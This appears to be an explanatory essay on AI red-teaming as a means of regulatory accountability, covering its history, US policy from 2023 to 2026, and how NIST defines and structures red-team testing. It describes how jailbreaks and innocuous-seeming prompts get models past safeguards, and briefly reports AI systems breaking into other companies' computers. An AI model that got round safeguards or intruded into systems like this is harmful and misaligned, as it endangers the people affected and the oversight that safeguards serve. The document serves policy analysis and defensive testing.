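# AI Red-Teaming as a Tool of Regulatory Accountability

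## What AI red-teaming is and how regulators took it up

AI red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system by trying to make it fail, often with the methods an adversary would use. The testers are called a red team. Companies that build large AI models run these tests on their own products. To hold developers to account, the US government has encouraged the tests since 2023 and for a time required companies to report the results. It assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, to work out what a proper test consists of.

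### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red-teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran military simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up permanent red team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers how to challenge their own side's assumptions and argue the contrary case. These teams attacked plans, and the flaw they hoped to find was often a shared belief that nobody had checked.

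Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Security red teams later also used deceptive emails, impersonated staff and tried to enter buildings. Penetration testing is narrower, because its testers look for exploitable weaknesses in a given system, whereas a red team pursues an objective by any route a real attacker might take and also learns whether the defenders notice. Success in both is fairly easy to recognise because it depends on whether the testers got in.

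Generative AI, which produces open-ended text, images, code or actions rather than a single score or decision, changed what counts as a failure. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has failed even if nobody has broken into the system. The harm is in the output, and an ordinary typed sentence may be enough to produce it. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, describe the usual method as prompting a model for content its developer meant to prevent, such as offensive, dangerous or deceptive material. They were writing a week after a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker convention, where players attacked models and also imitated everyday users who might run into harm by accident.

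A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers score the same way for every model, which allows comparison, but it does not adapt to each model as a human attacker would. In an audit, someone checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A red team need not reach such a conclusion, and may report only that it got past the safeguards and how it did so.

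President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) gave the US government's first formal definition of AI red-teaming, and it was broad. It defined the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs and the potential for misuse. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out that this is much broader than the security meaning of the term, since it does not even require an adversarial attack. The definition arguably covers penetration tests, automated scanning and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Geiger and Chopra warned against treating these as the same thing, because each has its own method. A contract that asks only for "red-teaming" could be met by any of these.

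Majumdar and colleagues argue, conversely, that the practice has become too narrow. AI red teams mostly receive a finished model and look for bad outputs, while the older kind of red team could ask whether a plan was sound before anyone carried it out. Few AI red teams get to ask whether a simpler tool than AI would solve the problem, or who might turn the product against its users. The two criticisms are compatible, because the list of things that count as failure has grown while the object under test has shrunk from a whole undertaking to one of its components. Their account of the history seems right, but the narrow exercise has an advantage for regulators. Friedler, Singh and colleagues observe in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree that the team has found a flaw, and it is much easier to agree that a model has disclosed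 a credit card number than that a business plan rests on a bad assumption.

### When a test holds someone to account

Finding a flaw does not oblige anybody to do anything about it. An accountability mechanism is an arrangement under which a developer must answer to someone else for a system, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. For red-teaming to work as one, four things have to be in place:

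- a duty to test, so that the developer cannot simply skip the exercise;
- a tester with enough skill, access and distance from the product to find what its builders overlooked;
- someone outside the development team who is entitled to see the result;
- a consequence if the result is bad or the developer leaves the flaw alone.

Suppose a bank is about to launch a chatbot for its customers. Ten testers spend two weeks trying to get it to disclose other people's account details, and succeed in 30 of 400 attempts. If the bank's head of product ordered the test on her own initiative, she can have her engineers fix the easy cases and put off the rest until after the launch. This is internal quality control, and it may be very good, but no customer or supervisor will ever learn that the test took place. Now suppose a rule requires the bank to have outsiders test the chatbot before launch. Their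 report goes to both the bank and the banking supervisor, and the chatbot stays offline until a second test shows that the leak has closed. Even if the first test produces the same results, the head of product can no longer decide alone what they mean.

Friedler and colleagues accept that a company's own engineers can do useful work as testers in this scheme. But they say a closed exercise needs extra care to include people far enough from the system's development to find unexpected failures, and that it gives up the chance to earn public trust. An external red team consists of testers who took no part in building the system. Their independence otherwise varies widely, since the developer may pay them, choose them or decide what they get to see. Friedler and colleagues argue that outside testing is effective only if the testers have full access to the system and if, before the exercise starts,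 someone has committed the money and staff to deal with what they find.

Singh and colleagues argue that red-teaming can support accountability only if laws, regulations and enforcement already back it. This may be slightly too strong, since even without a law, a large customer can impose a consequence by refusing to buy a model that lacks a satisfactory test report. But customers protect themselves first, and it is hard to see who other than a public authority would impose consequences for harms to people who have no contract with the developer.

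### The American record, 2023 to 2026

US policy began with promises. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), put red-teaming first. The companies undertook to have their models red-teamed both internally and externally, to draw on independent experts, and to give significant attention to five areas:

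- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes it easier to develop a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of a model to make copies of itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

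They also promised to publish reports on significant new models. The reports would include the results of adversarial testing, but companies could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible. They separately committed to offering bounties or prizes to outsiders who found flaws that the red teams had missed.

The scope was narrower than the list suggests. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded every model already in public use and any new model from a company that was still catching up. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September and set the threshold at the most advanced model of the company making the promise. Under that wording, even a company well behind the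 leaders had promised to test any new model that surpassed its own previous best.

The commitments did reasonably well on two of the four requirements. They called for outside testers and gave the public some right to expect a report. However, the companies had taken on the duty voluntarily, and the text did not say what would happen if one of them broke its commitments. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

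Three months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created a limited binding obligation. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of dual-use foundation models (large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety) had to give the federal government their red-team results and describe any measures they had taken in response. This was the first time anyone outside the companies was entitled to see the results. The order also gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for the tests. The section that created the reporting duty did not make a model's release depend on the results.

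The arrangement lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, which ended the federal duty to report. On June 3, 2025, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the testing unit inside NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the change as freeing innovators from standards that had limited them. CAISI was to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement does not list bias and discrimination, which the 2023 commitments covered, among the unit's tasks.

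Trump's own order on testing advanced models, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), came on June 2, 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also provides for a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at hacking. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The order never uses the word "red-teaming", but agencies with early access to a model could attack it, and in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) the Congressional Research Service expects them to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. The Service also sees federal attention shifting from AI safety to AI security, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

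In 2026 the government was in a stronger position to test AI models than in 2023, but it had a weaker basis for requiring tests. The June order did not specify what would happen to a developer whose model tested badly, though developers could still face consequences by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions, as a separate approach, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

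On August 3 a White House official said that the government's voluntary AI safety tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, in Anthropic's case during cybersecurity tests. More than a month after the announcement, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

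CAISI changed again that autumn. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and by October the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Documents from before then use the older name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the unit's senior officials were to move to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division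 with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

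## Why generative AI came to be checked mainly by red-teaming

Some AI systems can be checked with an established measure. Suppose a hiring tool decides which applicants get an interview, and it passes 500 of 1,000 men but only 300 of 1,000 women. The women's pass rate (30%) is 0.6 times the men's (50%). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages one group.

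An audit can report this ratio, but the ratio does not establish whether the employer broke the law. With ten applicants in each group, the disparity could easily be chance, and even a statistically solid disparity may have a defence if the tool measures something the job requires. Still, two auditors with the same records will get the same figure, the employer could have known the threshold in advance, and nobody has to trick the tool into misbehaving. A red team might well miss the problem, because each rejection looks unremarkable on its own.

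The federal government applied similar logic to its own AI. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had to find out whether AI systems that affect people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups in real use. If they could not adequately reduce a system's risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using it for decisions.

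### What a general chatbot lacks

A chatbot has no pass rate because it has no single decision to make. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, gives the fullest account of how this affects testing. The researchers interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public red-teaming events, including the 2023 contest at DEF CON.

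The researchers' interviewees repeatedly mentioned the range of outputs a generative model can produce. Testers have to sort these into wanted and unwanted behaviour, which itself requires judgement. The range of uses is just as wide. The same model may draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a diagnosis and write code, and its developer often has little idea which uses people will have for it. One specialist in auditing algorithms said that without known uses it is hard to say "what even is a harm".

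Training data is also too large for anyone to read, so developers do not fully know what their models have learned from. Researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse imagery in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. This also weakens ordinary exams, since a model may have seen the questions in training. In addition, some users are hostile and search for a model's worst failures, which an average score can hide. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text through the same channel, so a user can write text that passes for an instruction.

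Even if all these problems were solved, people would still disagree about the right answer. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races because Google had been adding hidden text to users' prompts. The text was meant to keep a request for, say, a chief executive from returning only white men. Some critics thought a model should not reproduce historical bias, others thought erasing it was dishonest, and there is no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule to settle the dispute.

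A chatbot can be measured on individual tasks. If it is given 2,000 CVs and told to choose whom to interview, it has a pass rate like any other hiring tool. Benchmarks also yield scores. But each of these numbers covers one task, and there is no sensible way to combine them into a figure for the whole system. Practitioners seem to agree. One told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming makes up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models, and added that the team ran other evaluations but considered red-teaming among the most faithful to reality.

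### The case its supporters make

Red-teaming requires few resources. Singh and colleagues reduce most exercises to four steps: gather some critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse what they find in order to fix it. For a public chatbot, that access may be just a text box. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people with no official role were sharing jailbreaks on social media and on the code-sharing site GitHub.

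A red team can also start work before standards exist, because a tester can often recognise a bad answer on sight, whereas an auditor needs criteria first. When Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models in 2022, it left them to judge what counted as harmful. This was a loose test, since two groups of workers might well disagree, but it produced a dataset of successful attacks when red-teaming had no official definition. In 2023 governments wanted something they could ask for immediately.

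Supporters' main argument for red-teaming is that testers who are free to improvise find failures that a benchmark's makers did not think of. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge of 2023, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Prompts with the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity, and a request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. A filter that checks prompts for offensive words would have let both through. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teams exist for "the stuff you haven't considered". The same person complained that much of what is now called red-teaming is routine scanning that a developer should have done before release, so the advantage depends on testers being free to explore.

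Red-teamers' findings are also easy to understand. A finding consists of a prompt and the model's response, and a legislator or a judge can read both in a minute, whereas a score of 71% on a toxicity benchmark would need a lot of explanation. Other people can also reuse the findings. The DEF CON contest, which asked participants to look for 21 kinds of vulnerability in models from eight developers, produced an open dataset of harmful conversations that became the basis of a bounty programme the next year.

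Companies have their own reason to like red-teaming through the text box, since it lets them keep the code, the training data and the model's internal parameters secret. Testers learn what a model does but not how its developer built it, whereas full documentation of the training data would expose far more. But testers who see less will probably find less, and Friedler and colleagues' demand for full access is hard to reconcile with a company's wish for secrecy.

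Some of the strongest endorsements of red-teaming came from interested parties. In The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order*, HackerOne, which connects organisations with freelance hackers and sells such tests, called red-teaming the fastest way to make models significantly more secure. But support also came from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. *MITRE policy group* (Livesay, 2024) reports that MITRE urged the government to require red-teaming of high-risk AI systems before agencies buy them, and argued that it could reduce risks before release and during operation.

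### Why it was easy to agree on

When officials turned to red-teaming in 2023, many companies were already doing it. Microsoft had set up an AI red team in 2018, which soon looked for offensive and false content as well as security holes. In 2020 a group led by OpenAI, with members from industry, universities and nonprofits, proposed red-teaming as one way to check developers' claims about their systems. The practice then spread quickly. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind used one language model to generate attacks on another, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic published its red-teaming work with crowdworkers.

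Red-teaming already had organised advocates by the time the government began to write rules. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research, told NIST that many of its members were deeply involved in deploying, testing and red-teaming AI. HackerOne lobbied OMB to include red-teaming in its guidance on buying AI. It welcomed the result in *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*, where it said that OMB had taken up its core recommendations. The lobbying does not make those recommendations bad.

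Red-teaming also appealed because it postponed the hardest argument, which was over how much disparity is too much. A threshold such as 0.8 forces somebody to decide that publicly. An order to look for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", the phrase in Biden's definition, requires no such decision, so people with opposite views of the Gemini affair could both support it. The looseness of the term "red-teaming" helped too. In the technical document that accompanied GPT-4, OpenAI called for clearer terminology but, for simplicity, used "red teamers" for everyone who had stress-tested the model.

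Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, and as Singh and colleagues point out, that is a judgement about how a model ought to behave. If the law does not make that judgement, whoever writes the testers' instructions will, and in a company's own exercise that is the company. Only the lobbying is on record, so how far such considerations moved officials has to be inferred. Whatever the motive, the effect on accountability is the same, because a developer that chooses its own definition of failure is partly marking its own work.

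### Was it ever the only mechanism?

From here it is a short step to the claim that red-teaming was the sole mechanism the US government chose for generative AI. Apart from the duty to report test results, Executive Order 14110 had a long passage on the government's own use of AI, and the wording there is a good test of the claim. In section 10.1(b)(viii), as the Federal Register prints it, Biden told OMB to give agencies recommendations on nine subjects. The first was "external testing for AI, including AI red-teaming for generative AI". The others were:

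- testing and safeguards to keep generative AI from producing discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive output, child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent;
- reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label what generative AI produces;
- the extension of the government's mandatory risk practices to AI that agencies buy;
- independent evaluation of vendors' claims about how well their products work and how they reduce risk;
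- documentation and oversight of purchased AI;
- getting the most from federal data that contractors use and enrich;
- incentives for vendors to keep improving their products;
- training.

The claim is right in that red-teaming was the only testing method the drafters named here for generative AI. But the list also includes safeguards and labels specifically for generative AI, and the independent evaluation of vendors' claims also applies to chatbots. The red-teaming item was only a subject for recommendations, whereas a neighbouring clause set out mandatory risk practices, including public consultation, checks for discrimination, continuous monitoring, notice to those affected and human review of adverse decisions. These practices applied to any use of AI that affected people's rights or safety, whatever the technology, so an agency that let a chatbot decide benefit claims would have had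 to follow them.

OMB kept to this division in M-24-10. It only encouraged agencies to write certain terms into contracts for generative AI, such as a demand for test results "to include AI red-teaming". Its binding requirements applied to AI that affected rights or safety. For these systems, agencies had to complete an impact assessment (a study of whom a system will affect and how), test the system in real conditions, have it reviewed by someone who had not helped to develop it, and conduct a new human review at least once a year.

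OMB (2024) went further that September in M-24-18, a memo on buying AI. It singled out generative AI that an agency acquires for general purposes and for many offices at once, such as a writing assistant for a whole department. OMB's reason was that an agency cannot know at the time of purchase all the ways its staff will use such a system, which is the interviewees' problem of unknown uses over again. Contracts for these systems had to make the vendor document three things:

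- its tests and evaluations, both before deployment and on a continuing basis;
- the results of red-teaming, including any by third parties;
- the steps it had taken to fix what these had uncovered.

The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis of the conclusions and, where practicable, to reproduce the results. OMB also encouraged agencies to have the documents cover nine kinds of risk, including information about chemical and biological weapons, false statements and breaches of privacy.

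This memo demanded red-teaming more firmly than OMB's other memos from 2024 and 2025, but red-teaming was only one of its requirements. The same vendors also had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI output, explain how they had trained the model, and use the best available practices to prevent harmful content. Agencies had to compare rival products under realistic conditions. The red-teaming clause set no pass mark, so a vendor whose model had done badly could satisfy it by honestly reporting the results and the fixes. The agency then had to decide for itself whether to buy.

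### What the 2025 memos kept

On April 3, 2025, a little over six months later, the Trump administration replaced both memos. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, took the place of M-24-10 and does not contain the word "red-teaming" at all. It retains seven minimum practices for what it terms high-impact AI:

- testing before deployment;
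- an impact assessment;
- monitoring for adverse effects;
- training for the people who operate the system;
- human oversight;
- a way to appeal;
- a channel for feedback from users and the public.

In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, described the new guidance as a refinement of what agencies already had. That description fits the general framework, but it fits generative AI less well, because the new guidance dropped the terms on red-teaming and labelling, along with the specific instruction to measure disparities between demographic groups.

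If an agency cannot see a system's code, model or data, OMB requires it to test the system in some other way, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs. This comes close to red-teaming, though the provision does not use the term. The difference is that a red team tries to make the system fail, while an agency could comply by asking only ordinary questions.

The seven practices also apply only where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or access to services. They do not cover an assistant that summarises documents for office staff, although M-24-18 had required red-team results for this sort of product. It is no longer clear that they cover the hiring tool either. OMB presumes that screening applicants for federal jobs is high-impact, but the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that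 AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the stricter treatment, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced the earlier purchasing memo, M-24-18. Red-teaming now appears only in a footnote, as an example of developing testing methods for general use, which the memo does not govern. The memo's terms on testing are still fairly strong. Agencies must try out the products on offer as far as practicable, and contracts must let them evaluate a system regularly. For independent evaluations, agencies must choose their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor must either give them the access and time they need or run the tests itself and supply results that others can verify where practicable.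 A small change in the disclosure terms matters for accountability. M-24-18 had barred contracts that stopped agencies from disclosing how they tested rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI and what they found. The 2025 memo protects only their right to disclose a vendor's testing methods and results "internally".

Red-teaming dropped out of the federal purchasing requirements, while testing, assessment and monitoring stayed. It returned in a minor role that December. OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require that the language models they buy meet the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also have a way for staff to report outputs that violate these principles. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White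 House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies may ask vendors for bias evaluations, benchmark scores and an account of how they have used red-teaming to guard against bias. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

Purchasing terms are still changing. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on October 1 that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, had issued an AI policy for immediate use ahead of formal rulemaking. An agency can already use the testing rights in M-25-22 to have a red team attack a general-purpose assistant. But OMB no longer requires vendors to supply the results by default, so the contracting officer has to remember to require them in the contract.

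## What NIST guidance says red-teaming is

A contracting officer who writes red-teaming into a contract will probably look for wording from NIST, which has published several definitions since 2024. All of them describe a deliberate search for flaws in an AI system, but they differ on who may conduct it and whether testers must act like attackers.

### The definitions side by side

The broad definition in section 3(d) of Executive Order 14110 consists of two sentences. The first describes a structured search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". According to the second, which also gives examples of flaws, the testing is most often done by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. Because both sentences use the word "often", the definition requires neither the developer's cooperation nor adversarial methods.

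The order is no longer in force, but NIST still uses its wording. Both sentences of the definition appear in the glossary of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines numbered AI 800-1. NIST's online glossary entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, contains only the first sentence, taken from SP 800-218A, a NIST publication on secure software development. The entry therefore omits the adversary and the examples of harmful and discriminatory output. Methodically checking whether a chatbot crashes on very long messages would meet this shorter definition.

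NIST gave a third version in AI 600-1, the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). This version adds inaccurate outputs to the flaws a red team might look for. On that wording, a museum chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours has a relevant flaw, even if nobody was trying to trick it.

NIST used a much narrower meaning in the pilot of its testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In the pilot's report, AI 700-2, NIST (2025) describes red-teaming as testing whether an application keeps to its guardrails when human testers attack or stress it. A guardrail here is a rule about what the application may and may not tell a user.

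The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, defines red-teaming differently. In *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post for the agency, Spring and Bawa define it as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". This definition excludes attacks by a company's staff on its own model. It can include an outside laboratory's standard set of questions, because it does not mention adversarial methods. Spring and Bawa also cite NIST's definition of safety, which concerns danger to human life, health, property or the environment. A chatbot that only insulted an ethnic group might therefore fall outside both safety and security.

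Applying each wording to three ordinary kinds of test shows how much depends on the choice:

| Wording | A company's own staff attack its chatbot | An outside laboratory runs a fixed set of questions | A program generates the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| NIST, online glossary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, generative AI profile | Yes | Arguably | Yes, alongside people |
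| NIST, ARIA pilot | Yes | No | No |
| Spring and Bawa, for CISA | No | Yes | Only if outsiders run it |

The agencies may differ over who does the testing because they have different jobs. NIST writes mostly for developers, who control access to unreleased models. CISA tests other organisations' systems, and had already received requests for penetration tests of language models when Spring and Bawa wrote. The two positions are compatible in practice, since an outside firm can work closely with a developer's engineers. But a contract or law that used CISA's phrase would exclude the in-house teams that do much of the work, whereas the online glossary entry would exclude almost nothing.

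Spring and Bawa mainly want to keep AI testing within ordinary software testing, which has existed for more than forty years. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order and fail unpredictably, so the need for repeated trials predates AI. The comparison works well when everyone agrees that something is a failure, but less well for Gemini's historically inaccurate soldiers, where people disagreed about what the correct output was.

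### Red-teaming as public feedback

In Appendix A of the generative AI profile, NIST classifies red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", along with two less adversarial methods. One is participatory engagement, such as focus groups and surveys of the people a system affects. The other is field testing, in which researchers observe how people use the system under realistic conditions and what they do with its answers. NIST means all three to check whether a system works as intended and whether the developer's conventional measurements are right.

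This is an odd home for a practice that NIST also describes as taking place in a controlled environment with the developer's help. It makes more sense in the light of the four types of red-teaming that NIST lists:

- General public: ordinary users bring their own experience to the task, perhaps with some instructions. NIST thinks this works better with large groups.
- Expert: specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity do the testing.
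- Combination: experts and members of the public work together, for instance with experts checking or rewriting prompts that the public wrote.
- Human/AI: a generative model works with a human team, which can cost less than human testers alone.

The 2023 DEF CON contest was general public red-teaming, and OpenAI's use of outside specialists on DALL·E 2 was expert red-teaming. NIST does not rank these types. It notes that people and AI systems may be better at provoking different harms, and that the quality of results depends on the testers' background and expertise. A team should know the field and social setting in which people will use the system. If members of the public take part, the organiser should follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and payment.

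The profile covers twelve risks, from chemical weapons and false statements to intellectual property and the environmental cost of computing. Red-teaming suits some of these better than others, since prompting a model can't show how much electricity its developer used. NIST warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate or may not match real use, and that jailbreak tests may not systematically measure whether a system is valid or reliable. It adds that red-team results need further analysis before an organisation bases decisions on them.

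### Practice 4.2, the nearest thing to a procedure

The profile does not explain how to run a red-teaming exercise. Biden had ordered guidelines for that within 270 days, and NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 on the deadline, July 26, 2024. After more than 70 experts commented, NIST published a second draft on January 15, 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the additions included long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

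NIST's draft is much narrower in scope than the definition in its glossary. It covers only deliberate misuse of a powerful model to threaten public safety or national security, for example to build a weapon, mount a cyberattack or produce child abuse imagery. It also covers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available.

Before training a model, a developer should list threat profiles. Each one describes a malicious task, who might attempt it, how they could use the model and how harm would follow. One profile might describe a small criminal gang that uses a model to write ransomware and then locks a hospital's records. The purpose of Practice 4.2, "Red-team safeguards", is to find out whether such a gang could get past the safeguards.

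NIST makes nine recommendations and leaves most of the reasons for them implicit:

1. Fix a goal in advance and see whether a red team with adequate resources can reach it under realistic conditions. The team may attempt a substitute, or proxy task, if it is at least as easy as the real harm. A goal fixed in advance keeps the developer from redefining failure once the results are in.
2. Choose testers for their ability to succeed, considering their expertise, their independence from the developer, the diversity of their perspectives and any conflicting incentives. Staff whose bonuses depend on a launch date have a reason not to look too hard.
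3. Give the team a clearly defined task and a measure of success, with incentives to complete it and accountability for doing so. Otherwise it may produce a handful of striking anecdotes that nobody can compare with the next test.
4. Compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and make up for any shortfall, for example by giving the team more access or splitting a hard task into parts. Two weeks of testing is a poor guide to what a gang can do in a year.
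5. Give the team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and state what it does not know about the design of the safeguards. A safeguard that works only because the testers know nothing about it may fail once the details leak.
6. Remove legal and institutional obstacles, for instance by waiving the terms of service and legal liability. Testers who fear a lawsuit or a suspended account will stop short of what a criminal would try.
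7. Consider every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary online connection to possession of the model's code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. A good result through a text box means little if someone steals the model.
8. Consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. If the team fails only when the safeguards are on, the developer knows that safety depends on them. If it fails either way, the model may simply not be capable enough to help.
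9. Take into account what may become public about ways around the safeguards, when the developer would learn of them, and whether a quick fix is possible. A trick that takes an expert a month to find takes everyone else a minute to copy.

The condition on proxy tasks determines how much a failed attack shows. Suppose the red team tries to make the model write a program that encrypts files on a test computer. Anyone who could get working ransomware for a hospital network out of the model could presumably do this too, so the chance of success is at least as high for the proxy as for the crime. If a capable team fails at the proxy, that is some evidence that criminals would fail at the crime. The team's failure would show very little if the proxy were harder than the crime, for example if it required defeating security software that the hospital does not have. The drawback of an easy proxy is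 that success can exaggerate the danger, since encrypting a few files is much easier than paralysing a hospital. NIST seems willing to accept that kind of error.

NIST acknowledges that a developer may lack the money, time or rare expertise to imitate an attacker closely, and that some realistic tests, such as trying to make a volatile substance, would be dangerous or unethical. Many of its recommendations are therefore about compensating for differences between the red team and the attacker.

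The developer should describe each red-teaming exercise, including the risks it addressed, its goal, who was on the team and what they knew, and what resources, access and time they had. The developer should also summarise the results, including how far the team succeeded and how the team interprets the outcome. An outsider can use the description of the exercise to judge whether a failed attack is meaningful. Including the team's interpretation makes it harder for the developer to present the results too favourably, although the summary need only be "high-level".

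NIST also describes how red-teaming results should inform developers' decisions. Developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, and should consider another round of red-teaming if they add safeguards to address a problem. If they cannot adequately manage the risk, they should decide whether to change or delay the release. They might also leave a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after the test ends. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST recommends regular public reports on test methods and results, except for details that would endanger public safety.

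NIST does not appear to have finalised this guidance. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gives the status since that day as "processing consultation", and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists the document only as a second public draft. Trump rescinded Biden's order five days after the second draft came out, but the draft cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, as well as the order, so the rescission did not by itself prevent NIST from finishing.

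### What NIST leaves to others

Even a final version would have been voluntary. NIST describes the draft's practices as suggestions that may not suit every context, and lets developers substitute their own if they can explain why those work equally well. The generative AI profile is also voluntary. A developer who ignores both documents breaks no rule unless a contract or law makes them binding.

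Neither document sets a pass mark. A bank whose chatbot disclosed account details in 30 of 400 attempts could not learn from them whether that was acceptable. Under AI 800-1, the test is whether the remaining risk is within the tolerance the organisation sets for itself, though the law may limit its choice. This gap was known, and risk thresholds were the first of five requests in the advocacy group Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). NIST had some reason not to set a threshold, since it regards methods for evaluating safeguards as immature, and a single figure for every model and every threat would be arbitrary. But a buyer still needs some figure, or at least a rule for deciding, before the results arrive.

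NIST also gives no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts. An "adequately resourced" team could mean three people for a week or thirty for six months, depending on the attacker the developer has in mind. A developer can therefore justify a small test by assuming an amateur attacker in its threat profile.

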